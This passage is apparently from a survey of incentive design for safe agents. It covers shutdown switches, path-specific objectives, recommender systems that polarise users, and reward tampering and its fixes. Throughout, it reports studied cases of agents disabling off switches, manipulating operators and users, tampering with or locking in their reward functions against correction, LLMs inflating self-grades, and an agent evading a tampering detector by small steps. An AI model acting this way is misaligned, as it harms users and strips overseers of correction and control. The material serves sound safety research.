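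An operator whom the agent hasn't manipulated reports accurately. Under the first model, a manipulated operator reports the next number up, with 0 following 2. Under the second, a manipulated operator reports the next number down, with 2 following 0. An agent that is confident of the first model manipulates the operator for the bonus and subtracts one from the report. This always gives the right option if the first model is true, but never if the second is.

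Carey and Everitt put the expected utility at more than 2/3 if the agent has the right model and −2/3 if it has the wrong one. An agent that doesn't manipulate and follows the report gets 2/3 with either model. Shutdown gives 0.

These figures fit a very small bonus, but the formula printed with the example has a bonus of 1. That would give 4/3 with the right model and 0 with the wrong one, so the mistake would do no more harm than a shutdown. A larger bonus also means the agent can be less sure of its model and still manipulate. With a bonus of 0.01, it manipulates only if it is more than 99.5% sure. With a bonus of 0.5, it needs to be only 75% sure, and gets 1 if it is right and −1/3 if it is wrong. The danger is therefore real for moderately confident agents, but the loss is smaller than the paper's figure suggests.

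### Constrained optimisation

Carey and Everitt's own design imposes the three conditions directly. The agent maximises any utility R it is given,

max_π E[R]

subject to

P(C = 0) = 1, P(S = 0 | do(H = 0)) = 1 and E[U_{S=0}] ≥ 0

where C is 0 if the human is vigilant and 1 if not. The result is shutdown instructable by definition, as long as some policy meets all three constraints. This is a mild assumption, because shutting down immediately meets them if the agent is able to do so and the human is then no worse off than the neutral level. The hard part is supplying the inputs, because checking vigilance and caution requires the human's true utility.

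With these inputs, the robot won't persuade an owner who would lose 2 a day as a result, even if persuasion would raise its reward by 1,000. A penalty in the objective would have to exceed that gain to prevent persuasion, but a constraint rules it out however large the gain.

Under a constraint, the robot still has a reason to look for something that the definition permits, such as covering the warning light when a faulty day costs the owner 30 instead of 50. A robot that earns 10 for each working day gets 8 if the light is visible and 10 if it isn't, so under constrained optimisation it covers the light. Under either indifference method, the robot scores 10 whether or not it covers the light, so it gains nothing by covering it. A designer could combine the two approaches by using an indifference objective as R, which would remove the gain from covering the light and keep the ban on harmful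 persuasion.

### Ranking safety above the task

*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* describes an agent that maximises a weighted sum of five terms, with the weights setting their priority. The terms reward the agent for deferring to the human, keeping the off switch working, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible effects and doing its task. In the one-round version, the deference term is +1 if the agent waits for the human's approval and −1 if it acts without approval or shuts itself down. The weight on this term is larger than anything the agent could gain from the others by not waiting, so every optimal policy waits. If the agent learns the terms imperfectly, its probability of acting without approval, lying or causing irreversible effects grows at most in proportion to the error.

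This secures obedience without requiring the designers to write down the human's utility as a constraint, but it doesn't secure the other two conditions. The proof that the human benefits assumes that the human is vigilant and that immediate shutdown has non-negative expected value, then applies Carey and Everitt's theorem.

The truth term helps with vigilance because it makes lying to the human a losing strategy. But the agent gets the full +1 as long as it says nothing false, even if it stays silent. A robot that knows about a fault and doesn't mention it scores as well on this term as one that reports it, so an owner without a working warning light may still approve the robot's work on a faulty day.

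## Path-specific objectives that ignore influence on people

Designers can remove an agent's reason to influence a person by leaving that influence out of its objective. Everitt and colleagues proposed this for the system that recommends posts. The system chooses posts after seeing a model of the user's original opinions. The posts can affect clicks by changing those opinions, so the graph admits a control incentive on the changed opinions.

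Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, simulated a system that acts on such an incentive. The system, trained with Q-learning, recommended 30 posts in a row to each user, choosing a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source each time. Seeing posts from the opposing side made a user more likely to click on posts from their own side later. The system first identified which way a user leaned, then mostly showed them posts from the other side, although these got few clicks at the time. This polarised the user, so later recommendations got more clicks. The system did this to all of the five simulated users except the centrist.

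Everitt and colleagues proposed rewarding the system for *predicted* clicks, using a separately trained model of the user's original opinions. In the earlier example, a user makes 4 + 3O − D clicks, and political posts (D = 1) beat apolitical ones by 6 to 4 because they polarise the user (O = 1). The predicted clicks are those of a user who hasn't polarised (O = 0), so political posts score only 3 and the system chooses apolitical posts. It still has a control incentive on predicted clicks, so it has a reason to find posts the user likes.

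The model's click predictions must not include the effects of earlier posts on the user. Everitt and colleagues suggest training the model to predict how many clicks each post would get if it were the only one the system offered. If designers skip this step, Kenton and colleagues' objection to models fitted to past users' clicks applies.

### Delicate states

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt turned this idea into a general method in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (2022). They call a part of the world *delicate* if a suitable reward for it is hard to write and an agent could easily do harm by deliberately influencing it. A person's political beliefs are an example.

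A reward can be hard to write for several reasons. There may be no defensible ranking of people's opinions, or the designers may not trust themselves to write one down. The agent may be able to alter the machinery that computes the reward. The law may forbid the reward, for example if it would encourage a trading system to move a market price. Designers may also want to keep roles separate, as when a judge applies the law without considering the political consequences.

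Path-specific objectives aren't meant to keep the delicate state constant. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) point out in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* that people also change their preferences for good reasons, such as hearing a convincing argument. A system with an incentive to preserve their preferences might try to prevent this.

*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022) instead penalises the system for shifting users' preferences. In one set of simulations, the penalty lowered the system's score under users' current preferences from 7.49 to 5.28, but raised its score under their initial preferences from −0.08 to 6.21. However, the penalty makes the system's reward depend on people's preferences, so it has the drawback that Carey identified in impact measures.

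### How to score an action

A path-specific objective counts only the effects of an action that travel along chosen causal paths. To calculate it, we take three steps.

1. Choose a default action ā, and fill in the policy that the agent expects to follow at later decisions.
2. Work out Z_ā, the values that the delicate variables Z would take after the default action.
3. Score each action a by the utility it would produce if Z took those values and everything else responded to a as usual.

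The score is

E[U_{a, Z_ā}] − E[U_ā]

The second term is the expected utility of the default action. It is the same for every a, so the agent can ignore it when choosing.

Farquhar and colleagues prove that a path-specific objective removes the control incentive on Z, the delicate part of the state. Their graph splits the state at each time step into Z and a robust part, which designers are happy for the agent to influence. They delete every arrow into Z from the agent's current and later actions and from the current and later robust parts. No directed path then leads from the current action to Z, so the graphical test rules out a control incentive. An agent that maximises the path-specific objective in the real environment behaves like one that maximises ordinary utility in the cut graph, so it has the same incentives.

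In the switch example, suppose the robot's state S is delicate and the default action is to leave the switch alone. We then score both actions with S set to 0 if the overseer presses the switch and 1 otherwise.

| Action | Ordinary expected reward | Path-specific score, without subtracting the constant |
|---|---|---|
| leave the switch alone | 0.8 × 10 = 8 | 0.8 × 10 = 8 |
| disable the switch | 10 − 1 = 9 | 0.8 × 10 − 1 = 7 |

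The robot now leaves the switch alone. Under the path-specific objective, it maximises the hypothetical reward, which is the 7 that we compared with 9 to test for a control incentive.

The result depends on which variable the designers treat as delicate. If they chose the overseer's instruction H instead of S, disabling the switch would still score 9, because it works without changing the instruction. Treating S as delicate also removes the robot's gain from sending the overseer a reassuring report. Sending the report would then score 8 − 0.5 = 7.5.

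However, a robot that ignores its effects on shutdown also ignores the harmful ones. If leaving the off switch out of a helper raised the robot's score from 8 to 9, the robot would leave it out. Causal indifference prevents this by adding a separate reward for shutting down.

### Choosing a default

Farquhar and colleagues suggest three ways to estimate the default values of the delicate state.

- A policy baseline simulates what would happen under a different policy that the designers trust.
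- A state baseline uses a rule for how the delicate state tends to change by itself.
- A fixed state keeps the delicate variables at their current values.

The policy baseline is the most principled, but it needs a good simulation of the whole system. A fixed state needs only a record of the current values, and works best if those values wouldn't change much anyway. The predicted-clicks design uses a fixed state, and so does current-reward-function optimisation, which evaluates future outcomes with the agent's present reward function. Decoupled approval, in which the agent gets feedback on a different action from the one it takes, is a form of policy baseline.

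With any of these methods, the default values must not depend, even indirectly, on the action we are scoring, because that would restore the control incentive. They also shouldn't depend on the policy the agent is currently learning, because then the usual guarantees that training will converge no longer apply.

### Going round instead of pushing through

In Farquhar and colleagues' first experiment, an agent tries to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long route always earns a reward of 1. The short route earns 10, but a person is standing in it. The agent can push the person into the river, which doesn't directly affect its reward.

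An ordinary agent pushes the person aside and earns 10. The path-specific agent's objective treats the person's position as delicate and scores every action as though the person were still on the path. The short way is worth nothing under that objective, so the agent takes the long way and earns 1. If pushing carried a penalty of 11, the ordinary agent would get −1 and the path-specific agent would still get 1. Designers could easily write that penalty here, but the method is for cases where they can't.

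The path-specific agent still responds to where the person actually is. In another version, the agent has a 10% chance of taking a random action at each step, so it occasionally pushes the person into the river by accident. It then takes the short way because the path is clear. It earns 1.43 on average, or 0.9 after the penalty.

An accident-prone agent therefore gets more reward than a careful one, 1.43 compared with 1. If developers trained several copies and kept those with the highest actual reward, they would tend to favour the ones that pushed people into rivers. So the path-specific objective has to apply to selection as well as to each agent's learning.

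### Systems that change their own data

Krueger and colleagues had already shown that selection can have this effect. They study auto-induced distributional shift, in which a system's own behaviour changes the data it later receives. For example, a recommender can predict clicks more accurately either by improving its predictions or by making its users more predictable. They call an incentive *hidden* if the system learns as though it weren't there, and *revealed* if the system would learn to pursue it given enough training and capacity.

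In one test, an agent plays a prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move. Cooperating reduces its current reward by 0.5 but raises its next reward by 1. The agent is trained to maximize only its current reward, so it should always defect. Ordinary learners almost always defected, but many learned to cooperate under population-based training, which runs many copies in parallel and regularly replaces the worst with copies of the best. Copies that had cooperated were earning more, so the selection process kept them.

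Some agents learned to cooperate even without this selection. A Q-learner trained only on its current reward cooperated 80 to 90% of the time in three of five runs. Its move usually matched its previous one, so it tended to receive high rewards when it cooperated, and it attributed them to the current move.

Krueger and colleagues tried to hide the incentive again by moving each learner to a different copy of the environment at every step, so that another learner benefited from its cooperation. This *context swapping* worked well in the simple tests but not in their simulation of a recommender system.

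Farquhar and colleagues tested their method in the same simulation, with 10 types of user and 10 types of article. Users became more interested in whatever they saw, and those who clicked became more loyal and visited more often. The researchers treated users' preferences as delicate but not their loyalty, because a recommender may fairly win loyalty by giving good service. Population-based training compared the recommenders' scores every 10 steps over a run of 2,000 steps. The path-specific versions calculated those scores with users' preferences held at their default values.

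On average over 100 random seeds, all three ways of setting the default slowed the drift in users' preferences. The policy baseline, which simulated random recommendations, did slightly better than the others. Accuracy hardly changed, loyalty shifted as much as before, and training took less than 15% longer. Context swapping slowed the drift at first but eventually increased it, because it made the recommender more accurate, and an accurate recommender shows people the same topics more often.

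Preferences still drifted under every method. Even random recommendations caused some drift, because in this simulation any article increases interest in its topic.

### Stability

An agent with no incentive to influence the delicate state can still influence it by accident. Farquhar and colleagues therefore also assume that the state is *stable*, meaning that side effects on it are unlikely to be bad. They compare this to the difference between safety and security in computing. Requiring people to type a file's name before deleting it makes accidental deletion less likely but won't stop a saboteur. The method suits systems that are safe against accidents but not secure against deliberate attack.

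The recommender simulation isn't stable, and a small change to the numerical example makes the example unstable too. If political posts attract 1 extra click instead of 1 fewer, a user makes 4 + 3O + D clicks. With opinions held at their default, political posts score 5 and apolitical posts score 4, so the system chooses political posts. This polarises its users, although the polarisation doesn't increase its score. The path-specific objective has removed the control incentive on opinions but left an impact incentive.

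Farquhar and colleagues suggest that political beliefs may be fairly stable, since people already face influences from many directions. They accept that proving a state is stable is much harder than proving it is unstable, which one example can show. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, doubt that many real systems are stable, and cite the recommender simulation as evidence. They count a system as having an incentive to influence people whenever every optimal policy makes people's preferences develop differently than they would have without the system, whether or not the change benefits the system.

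### What no experiment can measure

Beyond a single time step, designers can't generally find the path-specific score by experiment, because the same variable can lie on both a path that the objective counts and a path that it ignores.

For example, suppose that commenting on a post today makes a user more likely to click tomorrow and also hardens their opinion. The designers want to count the effect on clicks and ignore the effect on opinion. Half of users would comment on a political post, and half would comment on the default post. Tomorrow, a user will click 10 times if they commented and their opinion hardened, and otherwise not at all. To score the political post, we need to know whether a user would comment on it and whether the same user's opinion would have hardened after the default post.

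If the same half of users would comment on both posts, that half meets both conditions and the score is 5. If the posts would draw comments from opposite halves, nobody meets both and the score is 0. Each user sees only one of the posts today, so an experiment can measure how often users comment on each post but not how much the two groups overlap. Assuming that a user's reactions to the two posts are independent gives a score of 2.5, but no experiment can confirm that assumption.

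In a simulation, designers can run both versions of the same day, so the problem disappears. Elsewhere they have to make assumptions or use an approximate default. A poor approximation can make the agent choose worse actions, but it doesn't restore the control incentive if the default doesn't depend on the agent's action. Designers also have to decide which variables to include and which are delicate, and they need a way to observe a person's beliefs.

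### Changes that people would have made anyway

A fixed state can make a system serve people badly when they change for their own reasons. Kasirzadeh and Evans imagine a user who becomes interested in politics independently of the recommender. If the system keeps its old model of the user's preferences, it will rarely recommend political articles, even though the user now wants them. To update the model safely, designers would have to separate natural changes from those the system caused, which Kasirzadeh and Evans consider an open problem. The policy and state baselines both try to solve it by predicting how people would change without the system, but their success depends on the accuracy of those predictions.

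Carroll and colleagues argue that the method would be flawed even with perfect predictions. They class it with objectives that judge outcomes by the preferences people would have had without the AI system, and give three examples.

- Bob dislikes conspiracy theories and rates each one −100, but if the system shows him one he becomes a believer and rates them 100.
- Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, and his AI assistant could motivate him to become one, but he would then hate the life.
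- A news service's readers enjoy clickbait until it makes them lose trust in the service.

The table compares a path-specific objective with one that adds up people's ratings as they give them. The last column covers two more cautious objectives. One forbids the system from changing how people's preferences develop, and the other accepts a policy only if every version of the person would like it at least as much as inaction.

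| Case | Adding up ratings as people give them | Using the preferences people would have had | Cautious objectives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bob | turns him into a believer | leaves him alone | leave him alone |
| Derek | leaves him alone | pushes him to be a poet | leave him alone |
| news readers | shows news, then clickbait at the last step | always shows clickbait | show news |

A path-specific objective protects Bob but fails Derek and the readers. Without the system's influence, Derek would still want to be a poet and the readers would still trust the service, so the objective doesn't count Derek's unhappiness or the readers' disappointment. It prevents a system from gaining by changing people, but it also leaves out evidence that the system has harmed them.

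The cautious objectives avoid all three mistakes, but in most of the paper's examples they prevent the system from doing anything beyond its default. They would also restrict tutors and therapy chatbots, which are useful because they change people. Carroll and colleagues conclude that designers can't avoid deciding which kinds of influence are acceptable.

### Deception and language models

Sahbane, Ward and Åslund (2023), in *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, tested path-specific objectives in two small games. In one, an agent is strong 90% of the time and weak otherwise, and chooses whether to defend or retreat. It gets 1 point for defending when strong or retreating when weak, and 2 more if its opponent doesn't attack. The opponent sees the choice and attacks only if the agent retreats. Always defending averages 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 2 = 2.9 points, while acting honestly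 averages 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 1 = 2.8, so an ordinary agent bluffs when it is weak. The path-specific objective ignores the agent's influence on the opponent, so only the point for the action that suits its type remains, and the agent learns to be honest.

In the second game, the agent knows a number and its partner bets on it after seeing the agent's signal. The agent earns reward only through the bet, so when the objective ignores the agent's influence on the partner, every signal scores the same and the agent learns nothing. Sahbane and colleagues did better with a *shield*, which starts from a policy known to be safe and replaces it with a better one only if a check finds no deception. This produced the best honest policy in both games. However, the check goes through every possible situation, which would be impractical in a larger problem, and the designers have to supply the initial safe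 policy.

A language model that answers questions is closer to the second game, because it is useful only if its answers influence what people believe. But rewarding it for that influence is dangerous. Williams and Carroll (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained language models on feedback from simulated users and found that the models reliably learned to manipulate and deceive them. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable, the models learned to identify and target them while behaving well with everyone else, so an average score over all users could easily miss the manipulation.

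To apply a path-specific objective here, designers would have to predict what rating a user would give if the answer informed them but did not manipulate them. Holding all of the user's beliefs fixed would remove the information along with the manipulation. *MONA* avoids this difficulty only because it still rewards the agent for the overseer's approval. Removing an incentive also addresses only part of what makes a system manipulative, since *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023) lists intent, covertness and harm as relevant features alongside incentives.

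## Objectives for agents whose reward function can be changed

Path-specific objectives stop an agent from gaining by changing people, but an agent may also gain by changing its own reward function. In the earlier example, a robot earned 79 by editing its stored reward function and 8 by leaving it alone. Write-protecting the file would stop the robot, but designers often discover mistakes in a reward function after the agent has started work, so they need some way to change it. If people can change it, the agent may be able to influence them. Researchers have therefore looked for objectives that let people correct the reward function but give the agent no reason to interfere.

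### The path through the reward function

*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) gives the reward function its own node at each time step. At step 1, W₁ is the state of the world, A₁ the agent's action, F₁ the reward function in force and R₁ the reward, and later steps use the same notation. R₂ depends on W₂ and F₂. F₂ depends on F₁, W₁, A₁ and the reward function the designers intend, because the user may make corrections. The agent's first action can therefore affect its next reward along two paths, one through W₂ and one through F₂.

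- A₁ → W₂ → R₂: the agent earns reward by changing the world, as the designers want.
- A₁ → F₂ → R₂: the agent earns reward by changing how the world is scored.

The graph admits an incentive to tamper under the control-incentive test because of the path through F₂, but an agent whose reward function already gives every state the maximum reward gains nothing by tampering.

Everitt and colleagues illustrate this with a gridworld in which an agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The designers want diamonds, but the initial reward function mistakenly rewards rocks. The function is corrected if the agent passes the user. The agent can also step on tiles that switch the reward for rocks or diamonds between −1 and +1. An ordinary reinforcement learning agent gets the most reward by making both rewards positive and pushing everything into the goal area. Walking around the user to avoid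 the correction also counts as tampering, because the designers were relying on the agent to pass the user.

Tampering also gives an agent more to lose from a shutdown. A robot whose edited file gives it a reward of 100 a day instead of 10 loses ten times as much reward when someone switches it off, and it also loses reward if someone restores the file. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) argues that even the possibility of tampering later would give a capable agent reasons to preserve itself and deceive people.

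### The function, its feedback and its inputs

An agent can corrupt its reward in several places.

- It can change the function itself. Some versions of the game Super Mario have a bug that lets a player run arbitrary code by making certain moves, which an agent could use to set its own score.
- It can change the feedback that trains or updates the function. An agent that receives wireless updates from its manufacturer might write its own update, one that always pays the maximum.
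- It can change the function's inputs. A self-driving car might find a bug in its GPS receiver that makes it appear to have arrived, and stop driving.

Tampering with the function or its feedback changes F₂, but tampering with the inputs does not, so the diagram needs another node for how the function's observations relate to the world. The agent that collected power-ups in Coast Runners did not tamper with any of these. Its reward function worked as written but rewarded the wrong behaviour, and objectives that prevent tampering don't solve that problem.

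To protect the reward function's inputs, Everitt and colleagues recommend Bill Hibbard's idea of rewarding the agent according to its beliefs about the world instead of its latest observation. In another version of the gridworld, the agent can in effect tape pictures of diamonds over its camera. If it keeps track of what it has done, it still believes the real diamonds are where it left them, so the pictures earn it no reward. This approach works only if the reward function interprets the agent's beliefs correctly. Further training might change how the agent represents its beliefs, so that the same numbers mean something different. The agent's model of the world therefore needs the same protection as its reward function.

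### Judging the future by the present function

Jürgen Schmidhuber, who was designing hypothetical agents that could rewrite their own code, proposed that an agent should use its present reward function to evaluate the future. Everitt and colleagues call this current-RF optimisation, where RF stands for reward function. At step k, an ordinary agent and a current-RF agent maximise different sums over the later steps t:

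ordinary agent: E[Σ R(W_t; F_t)]

current-RF agent: E[Σ R(W_t; F_k)]

A current-RF agent scores future outcomes with its current reward function, so it can't raise its score just by changing the function it will have later. But the later function will still determine what the agent tries to do at that point, so the agent may drop an earlier plan because its goal has changed. This is called time-inconsistency (TI). Everitt and colleagues distinguish two ways for the agent to handle it. A *TI-considering* agent predicts that its later self will pursue the new function, while a *TI-ignoring* agent plans as if its later self would keep the current one.

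Suppose the current reward function gives a reward of 10 for diamonds and nothing for rocks, and tomorrow the agent has time to collect either diamonds or rocks, but not both. The user is about to change the function so that it gives 10 for rocks and nothing for diamonds. The agent can block this change for a penalty of 1. For the same penalty, it can install a function that gives 100 for rocks.

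| What the agent does today | Ordinary agent | TI-considering agent | TI-ignoring agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| lets the user make the change | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| blocks the change | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| writes in 100 for rocks | 99 | −1 | 9 |

The ordinary agent tampers because the new function will give it more reward. The TI-considering agent foresees that after the change it would collect rocks, which are worth nothing under its present function. It compares 9 with 0 and blocks the change. The TI-ignoring agent assumes that it will collect diamonds whatever happens, so it compares 9 with 10, lets the user make the change, and collects rocks the next day.

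Everitt and colleagues use the diagrams to show that a TI-considering agent's only incentive regarding its reward function is to preserve it, and that a TI-ignoring agent has no incentive to influence it. Both results assume that the function affects the world only through the agent's actions, and that it scores states of the world, not future reward functions. The first assumption could fail if other people can read the function, because an agent might then change it to persuade them that it will cooperate. The result for TI-considering agents also assumes that the function carries no information about how the world works.

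### Accepting correction and planning consistently

The TI-considering agent is not corrigible because it judges a proposed correction by the goal that the correction would replace, a problem that Soares and colleagues described. Its one advantage is that it protects its reward function from accidents and vandals as well as from its user. In the gridworld, it avoids the user and keeps collecting rocks, so the designers' original mistake becomes permanent. Carroll and colleagues describe a similar problem, "reward lock-in", in systems that always use a person's initial preferences. A therapy chatbot that optimises what a user wanted at the start might encourage unhealthy ways of thinking that the user would otherwise have come to question.

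The TI-ignoring agent lets people correct it but, like an agent with an indifference objective, has no reason to help them. If the terminal the user needs for the update broke, the agent would not give up anything to repair it.

A TI-ignoring agent also plans badly when it can foresee a change to its reward function. Suppose it can buy a drill today for 3 that would raise tomorrow's reward for diamonds from 10 to 15. It expects a net 12 with the drill and 10 without, so it buys one. The user then makes the change, the agent collects rocks, and the drill is useless. The agent has lost 3 under either reward function. A TI-considering agent that couldn't block the change would have saved the money.

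Designers may choose between these behaviours without realising it. Everitt and colleagues cite analyses suggesting that some variants of the learning algorithm SARSA produce TI-considering agents, while Q-learning may produce TI-ignoring ones.

### Learning the reward function without steering it

An agent can also treat the right reward function as something it has to learn. It can then prepare for several possible functions and plan for corrections. But it may steer what it learns towards a function that is easy to satisfy.

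In *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020) give the example of a child who asks one parent whether to become a banker or a doctor, and adopts whichever goal the parent names. Being a banker is worth 10 to a child who wants to be a banker, and being a doctor is worth 1 to a child who wants to be a doctor. The paper defines a learning process as a rule that gives the probability of each reward function after any complete history of actions and observations.

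The process is *unriggable* if the agent's policy can't change the average reward function it expects to end up with. It is *uninfluenceable* if the agent is only learning about a fact that its actions can't change. Formally, each possible environment μ must come with its own probabilities for the reward function R, so that after a history h

P(R | h) = Σ_μ P(R | μ) P(μ | h)

Whether the child's process has these properties depends on what the child believes about the parents.

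| What the child believes | Learning process | Effect of choosing whom to ask |
|---|---|---|
| the parents agree, and are equally likely to say banker or doctor | uninfluenceable | none |
| each parent is equally likely to say either, independently of the other | unriggable but influenceable | none on the chance of each answer, but it decides the matter when the parents disagree |
| the mother will say banker and the father will say doctor | riggable | it determines the goal |

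In the riggable case, the child asks the mother, because that leads to a reward of 10 instead of 1. If asking her reduced the reward by 1 under either goal, the child would still ask her, since 9 is more than 1, even though asking the father would be better under each goal taken alone. Armstrong and colleagues prove that an agent with an unriggable process never gives up reward in this way.

Unriggable processes can still create bad incentives. Suppose a coin flip decides whether an agent plays white at chess and is rewarded if white wins, or plays black and is rewarded if black wins. Before the flip, the agent can swap the two reward functions, so that it is rewarded if the other side wins. Each function still has a probability of one half, so the process is unriggable. But the agent makes the swap because losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

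Armstrong and colleagues prove that every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, and that every unriggable process has an uninfluenceable counterpart in a large enough set of environments. The counterpart has the same best policy, so the chess player would still make the swap with an uninfluenceable process. Such a process is therefore reassuring only if the model links realistic environments to reward functions that the designers would endorse.

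Riggable agents can also avoid learning their goal. In one of the paper's gridworld experiments, both parents would say "doctor", but an agent that hasn't asked gives equal weight to the banker and doctor goals. It expects a reward of 4.9 for going straight to the banker's money: half of 10, minus 0.1 for the step it takes. Asking would commit it to the doctor goal, which is worth at most 1, so it doesn't ask. Its reward is −0.1 under the doctor goal its parents would have given it.

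### Counterfactual reward functions

Designers can make any learning process uninfluenceable by having the agent use the reward function that the process would have produced if the agent had followed a fixed, harmless policy. In an example from Armstrong and colleagues, an agent told to maximise the reward written in an envelope in an hour's time can write the reward itself. If it is instead told to maximise the reward that would have been written there had it never been switched on, it gains nothing by writing in the envelope.

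In the gridworld, the fixed policy was "go to the mother", so the mother's answer defined the right goal. When the parents' answers were independent, the ordinary agent asked the father, who was nearer. It expected a reward of 5.2 but earned only 2.45 when scored by the mother's answer. The agent with the counterfactual reward function went to the mother and earned 5.0.

Everitt and colleagues show that the only incentive such an agent can have regarding its reward function is to learn what the function would have been. They note that even this could be harmful, for example if the agent forcibly interrogated the user. Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning gives the agent a similar incentive, because the agent can't change the preferences it is trying to satisfy. But the designers must specify how people's behaviour reveals their preferences. A counterfactual agent can instead learn how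 the user's updates arise, as long as they would arise in the same way under the harmless policy.

However, a counterfactual agent may ignore a real correction that the user wouldn't have made under the harmless policy. Suppose the user switches the reward from diamonds to rocks because the agent's digging has damaged the foundations of a house. If the agent had followed a harmless policy of standing still, it wouldn't have damaged the house and the user wouldn't have switched the reward, so the agent keeps digging for diamonds. Designers most need an agent to respond to corrections when its own mistakes prompted them.

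Everitt and colleagues suggest making the agent TI-ignoring about the learning process as a whole. If the process caused trouble, the user could then replace it with one that returns the latest reward function they had entered, and the agent would have no reason to resist. Without a change like this, the two aims conflict. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that a learning process is almost certain to be riggable if people can modify it while the agent runs.

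### Decoupled approval

*Decoupled approval* protects the feedback from tampering and fits easily into ordinary training. At each step, the agent draws two actions independently from its policy. It carries out one and asks a supervisor how much they approve of the other, and training reinforces only the action it asked about. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues prove in *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (2020) that this removes the incentive to tamper if tampering changes the approval for every action by the same amount.

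Suppose the supervisor gives 1 for working and 0 for tampering, but tampering adds 10 to whatever approval the agent then receives. If the agent gets feedback on the action it takes, it receives 10 for tampering and 1 for working, so it learns to tamper. Now suppose the agent takes one action and asks for feedback on another, chosen independently, and that it tampers with probability q. It receives 1 + 10q on average when it asks about working and 10q when it asks about tampering. The average for working is higher by 1 whatever q is, so the agent learns to work.

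The proof fails if an action can raise its own approval without raising the approval of other actions. Suppose tampering adds 10 to the approval of tampering and nothing to the approval of working. Working then gets 1 on average and tampering gets 10q, where q is the probability that the agent tampers, so the agent learns to tamper if it already does so more than 10% of the time. Uesato and colleagues suspect that the method can still work if, at each step, the agent is unlikely enough to choose such an action.

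They tested it in a simulated 3D world where the distance between two blocks records the feedback, so the agent can change the recorded feedback by pushing the blocks. The agent's task was to collect small apples worth 1 each and then unlock a door to reach a large apple worth 10.

| Training method | Episodes with tampering | Average true return |
|---|---|---|
| ordinary reward | 78% | 1.0 |
| ordinary reward, with a penalty from a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
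| approval of the action taken (Q-learning) | 26% | 9.5 |
| decoupled approval (Q-learning) | 12% | 11.9 |
| approval of the action taken (policy gradient) | 18% | 13.4 |
| decoupled approval (policy gradient) | 6% | 13.7 |
| true reward, which the blocks don't affect | 6% | 14.8 |

Decoupled approval with policy gradients reduced tampering to the accidental level. An agent with nothing to gain from moving the blocks still disturbed them in 6% of episodes. But most of the improvement came from replacing long-term reward with approval of single actions. Agents trained on approval without decoupling tampered only when they came across the blocks on their way to the apples.

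The detector caught every case of tampering by an agent trained without it. But an agent trained against it learned to move the blocks a little at a time, and tampered undetected in 46% of episodes.

These results come from two training runs per method, and a network trained on the true rewards gave the approval instead of people. A human supervisor would also have to judge actions that never happened, which is harder than judging the results of actions that were taken.

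### Planning in a deliberately altered diagram

In *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems*, Koen Holtman gives the agent two diagrams. The learning diagram represents the real world, where the agent gathers data. The planning diagram is built from what the agent has learned, and the agent uses it to find the best action, which it then takes in the real world. The designers deliberately make the planning diagram wrong about anything they don't want the agent to control.

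In the main example, people can update an agent's reward function through an input terminal. The agent can make 10 paperclips, or it can use the terminal to enter a function that gives a reward of 10^10000 per step. If its planning diagram is accurate, it enters the new function. It would fight people for the terminal even with a 1% chance of winning. To prevent this, Holtman redirects the arrows in the planning diagram so that the terminal's current signal determines all future rewards, and later signals don't affect the agent's later actions. The agent then gains nothing by entering the new function, so it makes paperclips. This makes the agent TI-ignoring, and the diagram shows the assumption it makes about its future.

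The same method works for a stop button. In the switch example, if the planning diagram leaves out the switch's effect, the robot expects to earn 10 by leaving the switch alone and 9 by disabling it. It therefore leaves the switch alone, and the switch still works in the real world.

This removes only the direct incentive. An agent that makes paperclips could still use the terminal's metal, so Holtman suggests putting the terminal far from the factory and making sure the agent can get scrap metal more cheaply elsewhere. A worse case is an agent that finds it can make more paperclips by threatening people. If threats work better once it has blocked access to the stop button, blocking the button becomes part of its best plan. Holtman also proposes stopping the agent automatically if its expected utility in the planning diagram goes above a set limit.

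### Trained systems, 2025 and 2026

Language models can learn to tamper with their feedback if training lets them. Africa and Ting (2025, *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*) trained two models with 7 to 8 billion parameters to grade their own answers on three tasks. When the grade was the reward, the models learned to give themselves high grades. On a summarisation task, their grades were about 0.92 higher than their actual scores, on a scale from 0 to 1. When the models still graded themselves but the reward came from an outside measure, the gap fell to about 0.55. Removing the path from grade to reward therefore removed much of the inflation, but not all. The remaining gap may be partly due to the outside measure, which compares a summary's wording with a reference text and can give a good summary a low score.

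In *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*, Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026) report the first practical test of current-reward-function optimisation that they know of. They add a filter to standard learning algorithms. When an experience brings an unexpected reward, the agent trains one copy of itself with that experience and another without it. It then compares the two resulting policies using its current reward estimates, and discards the experience if learning from it would lead to a worse policy. In four gridworlds and three simulated robot tasks, agents with the filter did about as well as agents trained on the true reward. One gridworld was a version of rocks and diamonds in which a switch makes rocks appear to give a reward of 10.

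The method needs some initial experience that contains no tampering. In a gridworld test without it, the filter made no difference. Training on a frozen reward model learned from that initial experience did as well as training on the true reward in five of the seven tasks, so the filter was essential in only some of them. The filter also made training on the robot tasks 1.8 to 4.2 times slower.

The filter has the same corrigibility problem as a TI-considering agent. If a user switched the reward from diamonds to rocks, the agent would predict that learning from the new rewards would lead it to collect rocks, which it currently values at 0. It would then discard the user's correction as though it were tampering. Opryshko and colleagues warn that a poor initial estimate can entrench bad preferences. Designers would need to send corrections through a channel that the filter doesn't check.

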